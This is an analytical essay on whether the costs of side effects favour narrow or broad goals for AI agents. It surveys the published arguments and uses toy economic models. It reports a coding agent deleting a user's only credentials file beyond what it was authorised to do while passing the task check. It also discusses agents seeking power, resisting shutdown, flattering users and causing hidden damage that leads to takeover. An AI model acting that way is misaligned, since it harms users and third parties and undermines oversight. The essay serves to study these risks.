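# Narrow and broad goals for AI agents when side effects carry costs

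## Narrow goals, broad goals and side effects

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money, with little human approval. Agents sometimes damage things not covered by their instructions. This damage results in lost data, legal claims or customers who stop trusting the product. People disagree about whether these losses push developers and markets towards agents with narrower goals. Some argue that they do, because an agent that attempts less does less damage. Others argue that competition favours broad goals, because an agent that takes on larger jobs with less supervision earns more than its accidents cost. A third view is that the losses favour agents that act carefully, whether their goals are narrow or broad.

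### A tidy folder and a lost password file

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example of the problem in its benchmark. A user casually asks a coding agent to clean up a directory of five files. Two belong to the project (a README and some notes) and two are trash. The fifth, .env.old, looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the credentials for the firm's live system. A cautious agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files. It still passed the benchmark's check for task completion, because the trash was gone. Three of the four agent products that the paper shows working on this request destroyed the credentials file.

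The agent was skilled enough, and Qu and colleagues class its failure as one of authorisation. They call an action "overeager" if it falls outside what the user explicitly or implicitly authorised and either changes something or reads something sensitive. *Overreach* is the more general word for an action outside what the user or developer authorised, whether or not it helps the task. A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that is not part of the requested outcome.

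Deleting .env.old was both an overreach and a side effect, but either can happen without the other. An agent that reads through someone's stored passwords has overreached, even if it changes nothing. An agent that runs a database update on request has not overreached, but it has caused a side effect if the update slows the firm's website for an hour.

Some side effects are harmless, and a few are welcome. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) suggest one way to define the negative ones, as those that lower the value still attainable under the true objective, which nobody managed to write down. The loss of the credentials fits that definition because it makes it harder for the firm to do whatever it wanted to do next with its live system, although the request to tidy up didn't mention those plans.

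### Scope and coverage

The *scope* of a goal has three dimensions: the size of the outcome, the time over which the agent seeks it, and the means the agent may use. A goal can be narrow on one dimension and broad on another. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *task goal* similarly defines a "task" as a goal that an agent can satisfy fully within a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Its best example is the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron.

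Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. The outcome is small and the deadline is near, but the broomstick can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, since its cameras might be faulty. Each extra bucket slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full, and therefore the expected score, so the best policy is to keep pouring with all the effort available, which floods the workshop.

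The entry's fix is to accept any policy with at least a 95 per cent chance of filling the cauldron at least 90 per cent full. This removes the reason to escalate, but it still allows the agent to flood the workshop, because a flood also fills the cauldron. Ruling that out requires a further limit on what the agent may do to its surroundings.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call goals "broadly-scoped" if they apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. Running a company for ten years and following a standing instruction to keep a codebase healthy are both broad goals in this sense.

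*Coverage*, which is separate from scope, is the number of things people care about that a goal takes into account. "Tidy this folder" is small in scope because it involves one directory, a few minutes and a handful of file operations. Its coverage is poor because it leaves out credentials, backups and anybody's need for the notes. "Help this firm without harming anyone" is enormous in scope and covers far more, including the credentials and the firm's customers and neighbours. Replacing the large instruction with the small one reduces what the agent will attempt, but it may also remove the only clause that protected the password file.

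But a clause like "without harming anyone" protects people only as far as the agent's notion of harm matches theirs. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that has learned two goals, to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its notion of honesty differs even slightly from the human one, a wide search for profitable strategies will probably turn up some that it considers honest but people would not. Breadth can therefore weaken this protection, because an agent that can consider more strategies is more likely to find a gap in it.

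The goal that an agent pursues may also differ from the instruction it received. A user might ask it to tidy one folder, but training might have left it with a disposition nearer to "leave as few files as possible" or "do whatever gets the user's approval", neither of which is limited to that folder. Ngo and colleagues think that training may even favour broader goals, because a goal with fewer restrictions can be simpler to represent. For example, "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English". A developer can narrow the instruction and restrict the agent's permissions, but it is much less clear that this narrows the agent's goal.

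### Why omissions and large scope both lead to damage

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out the basic argument with the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in the way. If the robot's reward depends only on the box, breaking the vase doesn't affect its reward. The robot then has no reason to avoid breaking the vase, and will do so if it saves even a tiny amount of time.

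A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but hand-written penalties cannot cover side effects the designer did not foresee. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that a designer has to specify both what to do and what not to do, and that the list of what not to do has no natural end.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the argument into a theorem. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world, but the agent's objective includes only J of them, where J < L. Resources are limited, so once they are used up, more of one feature means less of another. They proved that if the agent's optimisation converges to a final state, every omitted feature has its lowest possible value in that state.

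To prove this, suppose some omitted feature were still above its minimum in the final state. The agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the objective includes. That would improve the agent's score, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommendation system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can sum to at most 100. Suppose each value starts at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below zero. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement quality will raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the other two to zero. Its score on that objective rises from 10 to about 14, while the total the designer cares about falls from 20 to about 14.

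The theorem describes an agent that never stops optimising, in a world where everything people value competes for the same resources. In much of the real world, there is less competition. Most files in most folders are not in the way of anything, and an agent that stops once the folder looks tidy will leave them alone. A weaker point still applies to ordinary agents, which is that anything left out of the goal survives only by luck, or because destroying it brings no gain. In the five-file directory, the agent's job was to delete clutter, and the credentials looked like clutter.

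Scope matters because it affects how many chances an agent has to cause an accident. Suppose each action an agent takes has one chance in a thousand of damaging something its goal leaves out. The chance of at least one accident is about 2 per cent over 20 actions and about 86 per cent over 2,000. This calculation assumes that accidents are independent, which real ones are not, but the risk does rise the longer an agent acts.

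A larger goal takes the agent into more complicated environments, where, as Amodei and colleagues note, side effects are much more likely. With wider permissions, a mistake that would have deleted one file can delete a database. A small task also leaves more room for checking with the user. According to the entry *task agi*, a system with a limited job can ask its user questions before and during the work, provided it recognises when a situation is ambiguous. The agent that deleted .env.old could have asked its user first but did not.

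The risk of harmful side effects depends on an agent's ability as well as the scope of its goal. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it acts at random, it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because even getting a change accepted into the codebase takes considerable competence. Their theorems concern objectives that score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. Under the theorems' conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective of this kind tends to produce a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The theorems are about agents far more capable than a tool that tidies folders, but they suggest that an objective that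 omits things people care about becomes more harmful as agents improve, even if nobody broadens the goal.

The scope of a goal also affects *instrumental convergence*, the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources, influence over others and continued operation. Ngo and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's illustration that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot fetching coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, but only until the coffee arrives. An agent with a ten-year goal has that reason for ten years and can use far more resources. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) similarly argues that a player who mainly wants to win the current timed chess game should not use up the clock gathering money to invest in better chess. An agent may have a reason to seek these means without acting on it, and how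 strongly real systems show this tendency is a separate question.

### Who bears the damage

In the five-file case, the user who gave the order also lost the passwords. People who bear the damage from goals they chose learn quickly, and next time may write a tighter instruction, revoke a permission or buy a different product.

Now suppose the folder sat on a shared server and the credentials belonged to another company. That company is a *third party*, someone affected by the agent who is neither its developer nor its user. The user still gets a tidy folder. Unless the other company finds out what happened and can make the user or the developer pay, for instance through liability rules, neither of them has a financial reason to choose differently. They might still care, out of decency or fear of publicity. But a comparison of costs and benefits that counts only their gains and losses will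 miss the other company's loss.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. Amodei and colleagues say that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. *Be Considerate* (2021) makes the same point against methods that judge a side effect only by how it changes the agent's own future abilities. A change that helps one party can hurt another, so a measure based on only one party will get some cases wrong. Grace argues that costs to users should hold back the most goal-driven systems, but concedes in passing that the market will probably still favor systems that are more goal-driven than is best for society, because some of the side effects harm other people.

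### Where selection can act

A cost changes which agents exist only through *selection pressure*, a process that makes some kinds of agent more common than others. This pressure can act in four places, and damage shows up differently in each.

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and Ngo and colleagues expect systems to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward, whether or not developers intended them. A side effect counts against an agent during training only if it lowers the reward. Qu and colleagues point out that a run that destroys production credentials can still get full marks on the usual tests of coding ability, because those tests check only whether the task was done. Training on such tests would strengthen the behaviour that destroyed the credentials.

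The developer next decides whether to release the model. It can test the finished model for overreach, set the permissions it ships with, or hold it back. If the company expects lawsuits and bad press, that could affect its choice at this stage, before any customer is harmed.

Customers then choose which AI system to buy and how much to let it do. They notice damage to themselves, but what they know about damage to strangers comes mostly from the news. Grace adds that doubt alone hurts sellers, because even a well-behaved system loses some of its value if buyers can't verify that it behaves well.

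The survival of firms is the slowest of the four. A developer that pays out large sums or loses its customers will shrink, and its way of building agents will become less common. This works only if the damage costs the firm money, and soon enough to matter while a competitor is growing.

These processes can select for different things. Training shapes the model's goal, while a buyer chooses a product, which is a model plus permissions, prompts and confirmation steps. A seller can make the product narrower by restricting its permissions without changing the goal. Evidence that customers prefer tightly restricted agents is therefore not yet evidence that anyone is selecting for narrow goals.

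## The case that costs favour narrower goals

Grace makes the fullest argument that losses favour narrower goals, and not merely tighter permissions. She was answering people who expect economic pressure to produce AI systems that pursue their goals relentlessly. She thinks the same pressure also works against such systems, because their side effects make them worse products. Other writers reach similar conclusions for different reasons: buyers want work they can check, and specialised systems are more efficient than general ones.

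### How much goal-directedness buyers want

Much writing on AI risk treats an advanced AI as a *utility maximiser*, a system that always takes the action it expects to score best on one fixed measure of outcomes. For many such measures, instrumental convergence gives it a reason to control as much as it can. Grace points out that no physical system fully fits this description, because the calculation is intractable. She calls real systems, which resemble utility maximisers only to some degree, "pseudo-agents".

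She illustrates the range with a thermostat. A simple one switches the heating on and off, a cleverer one also controls the windows, and an extreme system keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. The means grow enormously across these examples while the outcome stays small, so her argument is mostly about the means dimension of scope, although she also discusses time.

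According to Grace, people pay for goal-directedness because it automates high-level strategy. Without it, a person has to decide what would achieve the objective and ask the system for each piece of work. A "weak pseudo-agent" can take over part of that job. It makes an objective more likely to be achieved, without searching for novel ways to do so or modifying itself to pursue the objective more consistently. She imagines a house-tidying machine made of a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules. It would work reliably in familiar conditions and would have no tendency to invent strange ways of getting a house tidy, but it might fail in an unfamiliar house.

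People who fear utility maximisers think that a small error in the goal leads to a very bad outcome. Grace accepts this premise for the sake of argument and infers that the same mechanism should also cause failures well short of catastrophe whenever users can't fully specify what they want. Users would find that the more a system resembles a maximiser, the more its results differ from what they expected. The most profitable system would then be one that satisfies many of their wishes and stops before the side effects outweigh the gains.

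Her argument presents a difficulty for her opponents. If strongly goal-directed systems tend to go wrong, they are bad products, and if they rarely go wrong, there is less to fear from them. But the argument depends on failures being frequent and visible enough to affect purchases before anything irreversible happens. A system could serve its owner well for years while causing harm that is rare or late, or that falls on somebody else.

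Grace supports the argument with a comparison to human staff, which she calls minor and anecdotal evidence. People generally prefer dealing with someone who carries out a role predictably to dealing with someone whose aims are broadly good but partly unknown. Employers would often rather have staff who follow rules than staff who try to advance the company in unforeseen ways. This seems right for many jobs, but not all. A shop gives its cashiers a rulebook and its head of sales a target, and it pays the head of sales more. The comparison suggests that buyers will want different amounts of discretion in different jobs, which fits her conclusion about an intermediate level better than a general preference for narrow agents.

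She also gives reasons to think that buyers lose little by stopping at an intermediate level. One is that people heavily discount the future. They often have goals for years ahead but rarely for a century ahead, so demand for AI systems with very long-term goals may be limited.

An agent also has to compete with people who use equally advanced tools. Grace lists three possible advantages for the agent: an equivalent tool may not exist, the agent can choose every step with the final goal in view, and it avoids the friction of passing work between a person and a tool. This friction matters most in quick, unimportant tasks. Someone who can multiply large numbers mentally will do it more often than someone who has to find a calculator, but anyone will find a calculator for a single large financial decision. If friction is the main difference between agents and people with tools, agents have the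 smallest advantage in large one-off decisions, where mistakes tend to do the most harm.

### Work that someone can check

The same comparison is central to Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other made up entirely of AI. They accept, for the sake of argument, that someone could build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they doubt that only such systems would be powerful in several key fields, leaving an organisation that restricted itself to short-term AI badly behind.

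They count many tasks as short-term goals, including winning a chess game, writing software that meets a specification, designing a bridge that carries a given load at minimum cost, picking stocks today to maximise next week's return, driving a car and executing trades. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's market value over the next decade, requires planning across large scales of time, complexity and numbers of people. By this definition, an agent that spends a week on a software project would still have a short-term goal, although its goal would be much broader than that of an agent that tidies a folder.

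The short-term goals all produce results that someone can judge on their own merits. A bridge must stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Nobody can assess a corporate strategy with confidence, however, until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman distinguish an "AI advisor", which recommends a decision and explains how it would improve some understandable measure such as revenue, from an "AI CEO", whose strategy has no short explanation and works only if the company keeps following it. Using the AI CEO would require blind trust. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would give it, since people already disagree about how to evaluate human chief executives.

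They also think the gains from greater intelligence shrink as plans get longer. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but chaos removes most of the advantage over longer periods. They expect business and politics to behave similarly. As evidence, they cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which medical doctors averaged 7.4, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees 6.7, and mayors 6.2. Those chief executives nonetheless earned about three times as much as the doctors.

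The Swedish figures are weak evidence for this. Firms choose chief executives for several qualities at once, which lowers the average on each quality even if all of them are valuable. The figures also cover only the range of human ability, so little can be inferred from them about a system far outside it.

Developers have another reason to prefer short tasks, which comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. If the reward comes only at the end and each step carries a 1 per cent risk of a dead end, about 37 per cent of attempts would get through 100 steps, but only about 0.004 per cent would get through 1,000. Barak and Edelman conclude that the useful signal may fall exponentially with the length of the task. They wrote when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Developers now routinely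 use it to train coding agents on tasks with many steps, so long tasks are less of an obstacle to training than they seemed. Critics also dispute the rest of the case, arguing that competition would reward firms for grading AI on longer-term results and that training on short tasks could still produce long-term goals.

Most of this argument concerns the value of broad goals, not the damage they do. It implies that a firm would lose little by giving up long-term AI, so even modest losses from side effects might be reason enough to do so. The emphasis on checking is more relevant to damage, because a buyer who inspects a design before using it can catch mistakes in time. But, as with the deleted credentials file, a check catches only the kinds of problems it was designed to catch. Customers who prefer checkable goals may therefore still get agents that cause side effects, unless the checks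 cover the surroundings as well as the result.

### Specialised services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed comprehensive AI services, a model of advanced AI in which narrow goals are the norm. Many systems each perform particular tasks, and together they can do everything that a single general agent could, including developing new services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time, which makes it narrow in all three dimensions of scope. Drexler maintains that a general agent pursuing open-ended goals indefinitely would offer no compelling value beyond what the services already provide.

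Drexler's example of translation shows why a task-bound system might gain nothing from planning outside its task. A developer improves a translation system by rewarding accurate translations and reducing the computation they require. If the system also planned how to acquire influence, the planning would use computation without improving any translation, so further optimisation would tend to remove it. Drexler therefore argues that optimisation pressure sharpens a system's focus on its task. A system limited to translation could still know a great deal about the world, since knowledge of medicine, for example, helps it translate medical texts.

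This reasoning depends on what the developer measures, because optimisation removes off-task behaviour only when that behaviour doesn't raise the score. If users rate translations more highly when the system flatters them, optimisation will strengthen the flattery. Drexler warns that competition may similarly favour AI systems that produce perversely appealing messages.

The efficiency claim resembles the usual explanation of why the economy is not one giant firm. A family business buys its smartphones because making them would cost far more. Likewise, an AI service would use other services instead of learning every task itself. But some products share costs, so one firm can supply them more cheaply than several firms could. A petrol station can sell snacks at little extra cost because it already has the building and staff. Economists call such savings economies of scope.

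Economies of scope turned out to matter a great deal in AI. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, published more than four years after Drexler's report, accepts many parts of the model but criticises its neglect of foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. According to the essay, Drexler's report gave the impression that developers would instead train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy.

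General models weaken the argument from efficiency, because a company that has paid for one can offer the next service at little extra cost. This doesn't by itself show that companies want agents with broad goals. The same model can translate a document for one customer and repair a program for another, with each job ending when the result arrives. But the translation example is less convincing for a general model, because a developer who optimises it for thousands of tasks has no reason to remove its ability to plan, which helps with many of them. Narrow goals then have to come from the instruction, the permissions and whatever disposition training has produced.

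Even if a collection of services could produce every useful good that a general agent could, a person who wants more money would still value an agent that earns it by any available route with hardly any supervision. Some of those routes would only transfer wealth from other people. The agent would then be worth much more to its owner than to society, and the claim that general agents add nothing would be false from the owner's point of view.

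*Bounded AI*, an idea from 2025, focuses on capabilities rather than goals. Its proponents want systems that are powerful within one domain but lack the combination of other abilities that would make them dangerous. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an existing example. They also want operators to be able to interrupt a system before its effects become unacceptable. The less certain operators are about a system's limits, the surer they should be that they can stop it.

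These proponents do not expect the market to choose bounded systems on its own. They think the leading AI companies are pursuing general systems because those look most profitable, and they hope a working alternative that sacrifices little short-term profit would change the companies' minds. They acknowledge that in some fields, including medical research and software for life-critical systems, the ability to help is hard to separate from the ability to do harm. A buyer in those fields who chooses a narrower product to avoid the danger also loses much of the benefit. Limiting a system's capability also doesn't determine what it pursues within its domain, so bounded AI is at best an indirect way of selecting for narrow goals.

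### The choice of scope as a small model

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, makes the argument more exact. It treats scope as a single quantity s, where an agent with s = 0 attempts nothing.

Suppose that scope s produces value a·s − b·s²/2. The first additions to scope are worth the most, and each further one adds less, until the extra value reaches zero at s = a/b. Expected damage from side effects is h·s²/2, which rises faster as scope increases. The person or company that chooses the goal pays for only part of the damage. Call this fraction the *borne share*, φ, which runs from 0 to 1. The chooser's payoff is then

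a·s − b·s²/2 − φ·h·s²/2.

The payoff is highest where its derivative with respect to s is zero, so a − (b + φh)·s = 0. This gives the chosen scope:

s* = a/(b + φh).

Substituting s* into the payoff gives a²/(b + φh) − a²/(2(b + φh)) = a²/(2(b + φh)). Total welfare is the value minus all the damage, whoever bears it. With a = b = h = 10, the results are as follows.

| Borne share φ | Chosen scope s* | Chooser's payoff | Damage left to others | Total welfare |
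|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 4.17 | 2.78 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 3.13 | 0.78 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.00 | 2.50 |

Someone choosing a goal who bears none of the damage will widen its scope until widening it further adds no value, and the harm to others then cancels the entire gain. Someone who bears all of the damage chooses half as much scope. That is still well above zero, so bearing the damage narrows goals by degrees and does not eliminate broad ones.

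The result is also consistent with Grace's concession that the market will settle on more agency than is best for society. Total welfare is highest at a scope of a/(b + h), or 0.5 here, and the chooser exceeds this whenever φ is less than 1. Grace also sees no reason to expect a very high degree of agency. Whether the model supports this depends on the borne share, φ, which in practice depends largely on the law.

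Scope falls as the borne share rises, but not linearly. With these numbers, raising φ from 0 to 0.2 lowers the chosen scope by 0.17, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 lowers it by only 0.06. The increase from 0 to 0.2 also achieves more than half of the possible improvement in total welfare. If this pattern holds in reality, a legal system that makes developers pay for a modest part of the damage could do a lot of good. Developers would have a reason to resist it, because the chooser's payoff falls with each increase in φ in the table.

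The formula makes the chosen scope proportional to a, the value of each unit of scope. If better AI doubles that value, the chosen scope doubles too, even for a chooser who pays for all the damage. Costs can therefore keep agents' goals narrower than they would otherwise be, even as those goals grow broader from year to year.

Greater capability may also increase h. Suppose h rises from 10 to 50 while the chooser still bears 0.2 of the damage. The chooser cuts scope from 0.83 to 0.5, as the argument predicts, but the best scope for society is now about 0.17. The chooser gains 2.5 and other people lose 5, a net loss of 2.5 compared with having no agent. In this model, total welfare becomes negative once h is large enough if choosers bear less than half the damage, but never if they bear half or more.

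The model assumes that damage rises with scope, which may not hold if a narrower goal also has poorer coverage. It also holds h fixed, so attempting less is the only way to reduce damage in the model, but a developer may also be able to reduce it by making the agent more careful.

Choosers in the model also know how much damage to expect. Suppose the true value of h is 10 but the chooser believes it is 1. Even with a borne share of 1, the chooser selects a scope of about 0.91, and total welfare is only 0.83 instead of 2.5. Making choosers bear the damage does little to guide their choice if they didn't expect it.

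Finally, the damage grows smoothly and never becomes catastrophic. A buyer can therefore extend an agent's scope a little, look at the losses and pull back. If damage stays near zero up to some point and then becomes enormous, the buyer has no small losses to learn from. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so the share of the damage it bears falls in a large enough disaster.

### Hard objectives and unexpected damage

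Some of Grace's critics think that her argument works only for easy objectives. They agree that a system could drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous or inventing strange strategies. But they argue that if humanity has so far failed to achieve something, such as preventing all diseases, a system that reliably achieves it must almost by definition find a new route. They expect most such routes to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people, whether or not the system is technically a utility maximiser. They also say that people will keep wanting harder things, partly because rivals raise the standard. For example, an election campaign that once only had to persuade voters must now persuade them against an opponent with equally good AI.

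Hard objectives also change the model, because its value curve assumes that a little scope is worth something, while half a cure may be worth nothing. Suppose a job needs s = 1 and is useless at any smaller scope. With h = 10, it causes damage of 5. A chooser who bears a fifth of the damage will accept the job if it is worth more than 1 before damage, while one who bears all of it will accept only if the job is worth more than 5. The share of the damage the chooser bears then determines whether the job goes ahead, but doesn't reduce its scope.

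Drexler argues that high-level design work consists of distinct subtasks and that dividing the work finely suits real tasks. Bounded systems could propose drug candidates, predict their effects and plan trials, while people chose between the options. Each system would have a limited job even though the whole project was ambitious. This works if people can understand the intermediate results well enough to choose between them, but less well if the solution depends on a long plan whose steps look pointless on their own. Barak and Edelman expect such plans to have little advantage in a chaotic world. This disagreement matters more for rare, very ambitious projects than for ordinary commercial work, where somebody usually already knows how to do the job.

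The critics are also unconvinced that limited time horizons would keep AI systems safe. They think that people have goals stretching over a century and would try to build systems that look that far ahead. More importantly, they argue that a goal lasting a few years is long enough to be dangerous. If a very capable system could take over the world within a year, doing so might be the most natural way to achieve a goal set for the end of the following year. This assumes far more capability than a typical commercial agent has, but it means that a market preference for goals of a few years, which Grace finds plausible, would give much less protection as systems became more powerful.

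The critics concede that people will mostly avoid building AI systems that they know will lead to bad outcomes, but they worry about outcomes that people don't know about in time. Systems might keep producing results that look good while the world slowly gets worse, so that nobody notices the damage. Or safety methods might work at every level of capability that developers have tried, then fail suddenly at the next one, with irreversible results. In both cases, buyers respond sensibly to the losses they have seen, but those losses are a poor guide to future ones. The proponents of bounded AI have a similar worry, because they expect companies to deal with the failures that threaten profits soon and to neglect rarer and larger ones.

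Grace's argument is therefore strongest when the damage is quick, visible and falls on the buyer, as with the lost passwords. If an agent slowly makes a firm's records less accurate while every report still looks fine, the firm may renew the contract.

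## The case that competition favours broader goals

People who expect competition to favour broad goals accept that ambitious agents cause losses. But they think buyers also give something up by choosing agents with narrow goals, and that a firm which keeps its agents' goals small to avoid those losses will fall behind rivals that don't. Agents with broader goals would then spread even if many developers and customers would rather they didn't.

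### Why firms would build agents that plan

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks whether anyone would have strong incentives to build AI systems with both agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system with agentic planning uses a model of the world to choose the actions that best achieve an objective. It is also strategically aware if that model is good enough to show what the system would gain from having more power. Such a system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, which plays Go, lacks this awareness because its model covers only the board.

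A system can have these properties without having a broad goal. For example, it can plan in this way during one small task and have no objective once the task ends. But a broad goal is hard to pursue without them, because it usually involves dealing with other people, handling unfamiliar situations and managing resources. If firms have reasons to build systems with these properties, agents that can take on broad goals will probably be available to buy.

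Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness. Planning is a general way to get a particular result in a complicated, new environment that offers few chances for trial and error. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning an election all fit this description, as do many of the smaller jobs within them, such as gathering information and managing a budget. Keeping planning agents out of these jobs would reduce the danger but also remove much of the benefit of AI.

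Firms might also build planning agents that no customer asked for. Carlsmith compares them to table manufacturers, who have an incentive to use flammable wood if it is the cheapest material, even if people would pay more for fire-resistant tables. Similarly, many useful tasks come with too little data to train a separate system for each, so the cheapest method may be to train a general planner and adapt it. Developers could even create a planner by accident, because a system trained hard enough to predict text might learn to plan internally, and they might be unable to tell. A buyer who agrees with Grace and wants a less goal-directed system may therefore not find one at a competitive price.

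Carlsmith is cautious about this argument because he thinks people have often been wrong to predict that AI will need an ability for a task just because humans use it for that task. Self-driving cars, for example, work with little understanding of the wider world. He would find it very reassuring if planning agents turned out not to be especially useful. But companies are building agents, as he expected. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. That is evidence of demand for agents, but not yet of demand for agents with goals that last for years.

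Carlsmith expects longer-term goals to be in demand too, because people and institutions already have them. Companies run factories for decades and governments pursue political aims over many years, and they will probably want to automate more and more of this work. Grace's point that few people plan a century ahead is consistent with many people having goals of five or ten years.

Drexler's alternative, a collection of bounded services, might not avoid broad goals either. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with several separate systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and another breaks the chosen plan into tasks. No single system has to pursue higher earnings for the company, but the combination does. This arrangement still has an advantage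 over a single agent because people can take over some of the parts, such as the legal and ethical check. Whether firms keep people in those roles depends on the cost.

### What a narrow goal costs in supervision

An agent with a narrow goal leaves more work for a person, who has to divide the job into pieces, write an instruction for each, approve the risky steps and notice whatever the instructions left out. Suppose a job takes an agent 40 hours and every handover takes ten minutes of a person's time. The employer can divide the job into 240 ten-minute pieces or ten four-hour pieces. The table compares the two options for this agent and for one that does the same pieces ten times as fast.

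| Division of the job | Person's time | Agent's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 pieces, original agent | 40 h | 40 h | 80 h |
| 10 pieces, original agent | 1 h 40 min | 40 h | 41 h 40 min |
| 240 pieces, faster agent | 40 h | 4 h | 44 h |
| 10 pieces, faster agent | 1 h 40 min | 4 h | 5 h 40 min |

With the original agent, the employer who assigns work in small pieces takes about twice as long as the one who assigns it in large pieces, but nearly eight times as long with the faster agent. Dividing work narrowly therefore causes a greater relative delay as agents improve. Longer jobs also need more handovers, so supervision takes more hours.

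Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes this argument about "tool AIs", which calculate the best action and show it to a person, and "agent AIs", which carry it out. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. The essay relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a process gets when only part of it speeds up. If people account for a fraction p of the time, even an infinitely fast AI can make the whole process at most 1/p times as fast. A trading firm whose staff account for half of the delay in each decision can therefore at most double its speed.

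Branwen thinks people found it hard to step in when the trading firm Knight Capital's software went wrong because a high-speed trading firm can't stay profitable with many people checking its decisions. The losses fell on Knight itself, which suggests that speed can be worth a large risk even to a firm that bears the damage.

Human checks may also stop improving results. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves that several programs suggested. According to Branwen, by about 2007 human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now mainly prepare openings. Supervisors can also lose the skills they need to spot mistakes, as drivers do when they always follow satellite navigation.

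But chess is an unusually favourable case for removing people. The goal is complete, the board contains nothing else of value, and everyone can see who won. In the five-file directory, by contrast, a person who glanced at the list before the agent deleted anything might have saved the credentials. An agent can also be autonomous without being allowed to use any means it likes. Competition in high-frequency trading removed people from individual decisions, but someone who works in the industry has objected that firms tightly restrict what their systems can do, even though those systems are among the most autonomous in use.

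The table also leaves out mistakes, which cost more when nobody looks for a long time. Suppose the agent makes λ serious errors per hour of work, and a person discovers each one at the next handover. An error then wastes half a stretch of work on average. If a handover takes c hours of a person's time, and the agent's hours are worth as much as the person's, then working in stretches of s hours adds a cost, for every hour of work, of

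c/s + λs/2.

The cost is lowest when s = √(2c/λ). With ten-minute handovers and one serious error every 12 hours, the best stretch is two hours. If errors become four times rarer, it rises to four hours. If an hour of the agent's work also becomes four times cheaper than an hour of the person's, wasted work matters less and the best stretch rises to eight hours. So a careful employer has good reason to give agents larger assignments as they become more reliable and cheaper. Damage that continues until someone notices it would shorten the best stretch, but only to the extent that the employer pays for it.

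Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because being able to act helps a system learn. A system that chooses which data to study can learn more from less data. Similarly, researchers who check a trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the measurements a fixed design would need. He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so it has all of a tool's options and some others. Adding options can't make the best one worse, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps.

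The proof is sound, but "best" here means best by the agent's own objective. For the robot moving a box, permission to break the vase is an extra option that raises its score but lowers the value of the result. Critics also point out that much of the agency in Branwen's examples, such as choosing training data or adjusting a neural network's settings, has little to do with acting freely in the world. A developer could allow all of that agency and still sell a product that only gives advice.

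However, a tool may advise its user to give it more agency. *Tools want to become agents* considers a user who asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources the user has. The AI is one of those resources and may be unusually good at carrying out plans, so the best plan may be to let it act. A user with competitors has a reason to agree.

Branwen concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. His claim is only about the direction of that pressure, so these obstacles could still be strong enough to hold agents back for a long time in some industries.

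### Natural selection among AI agents

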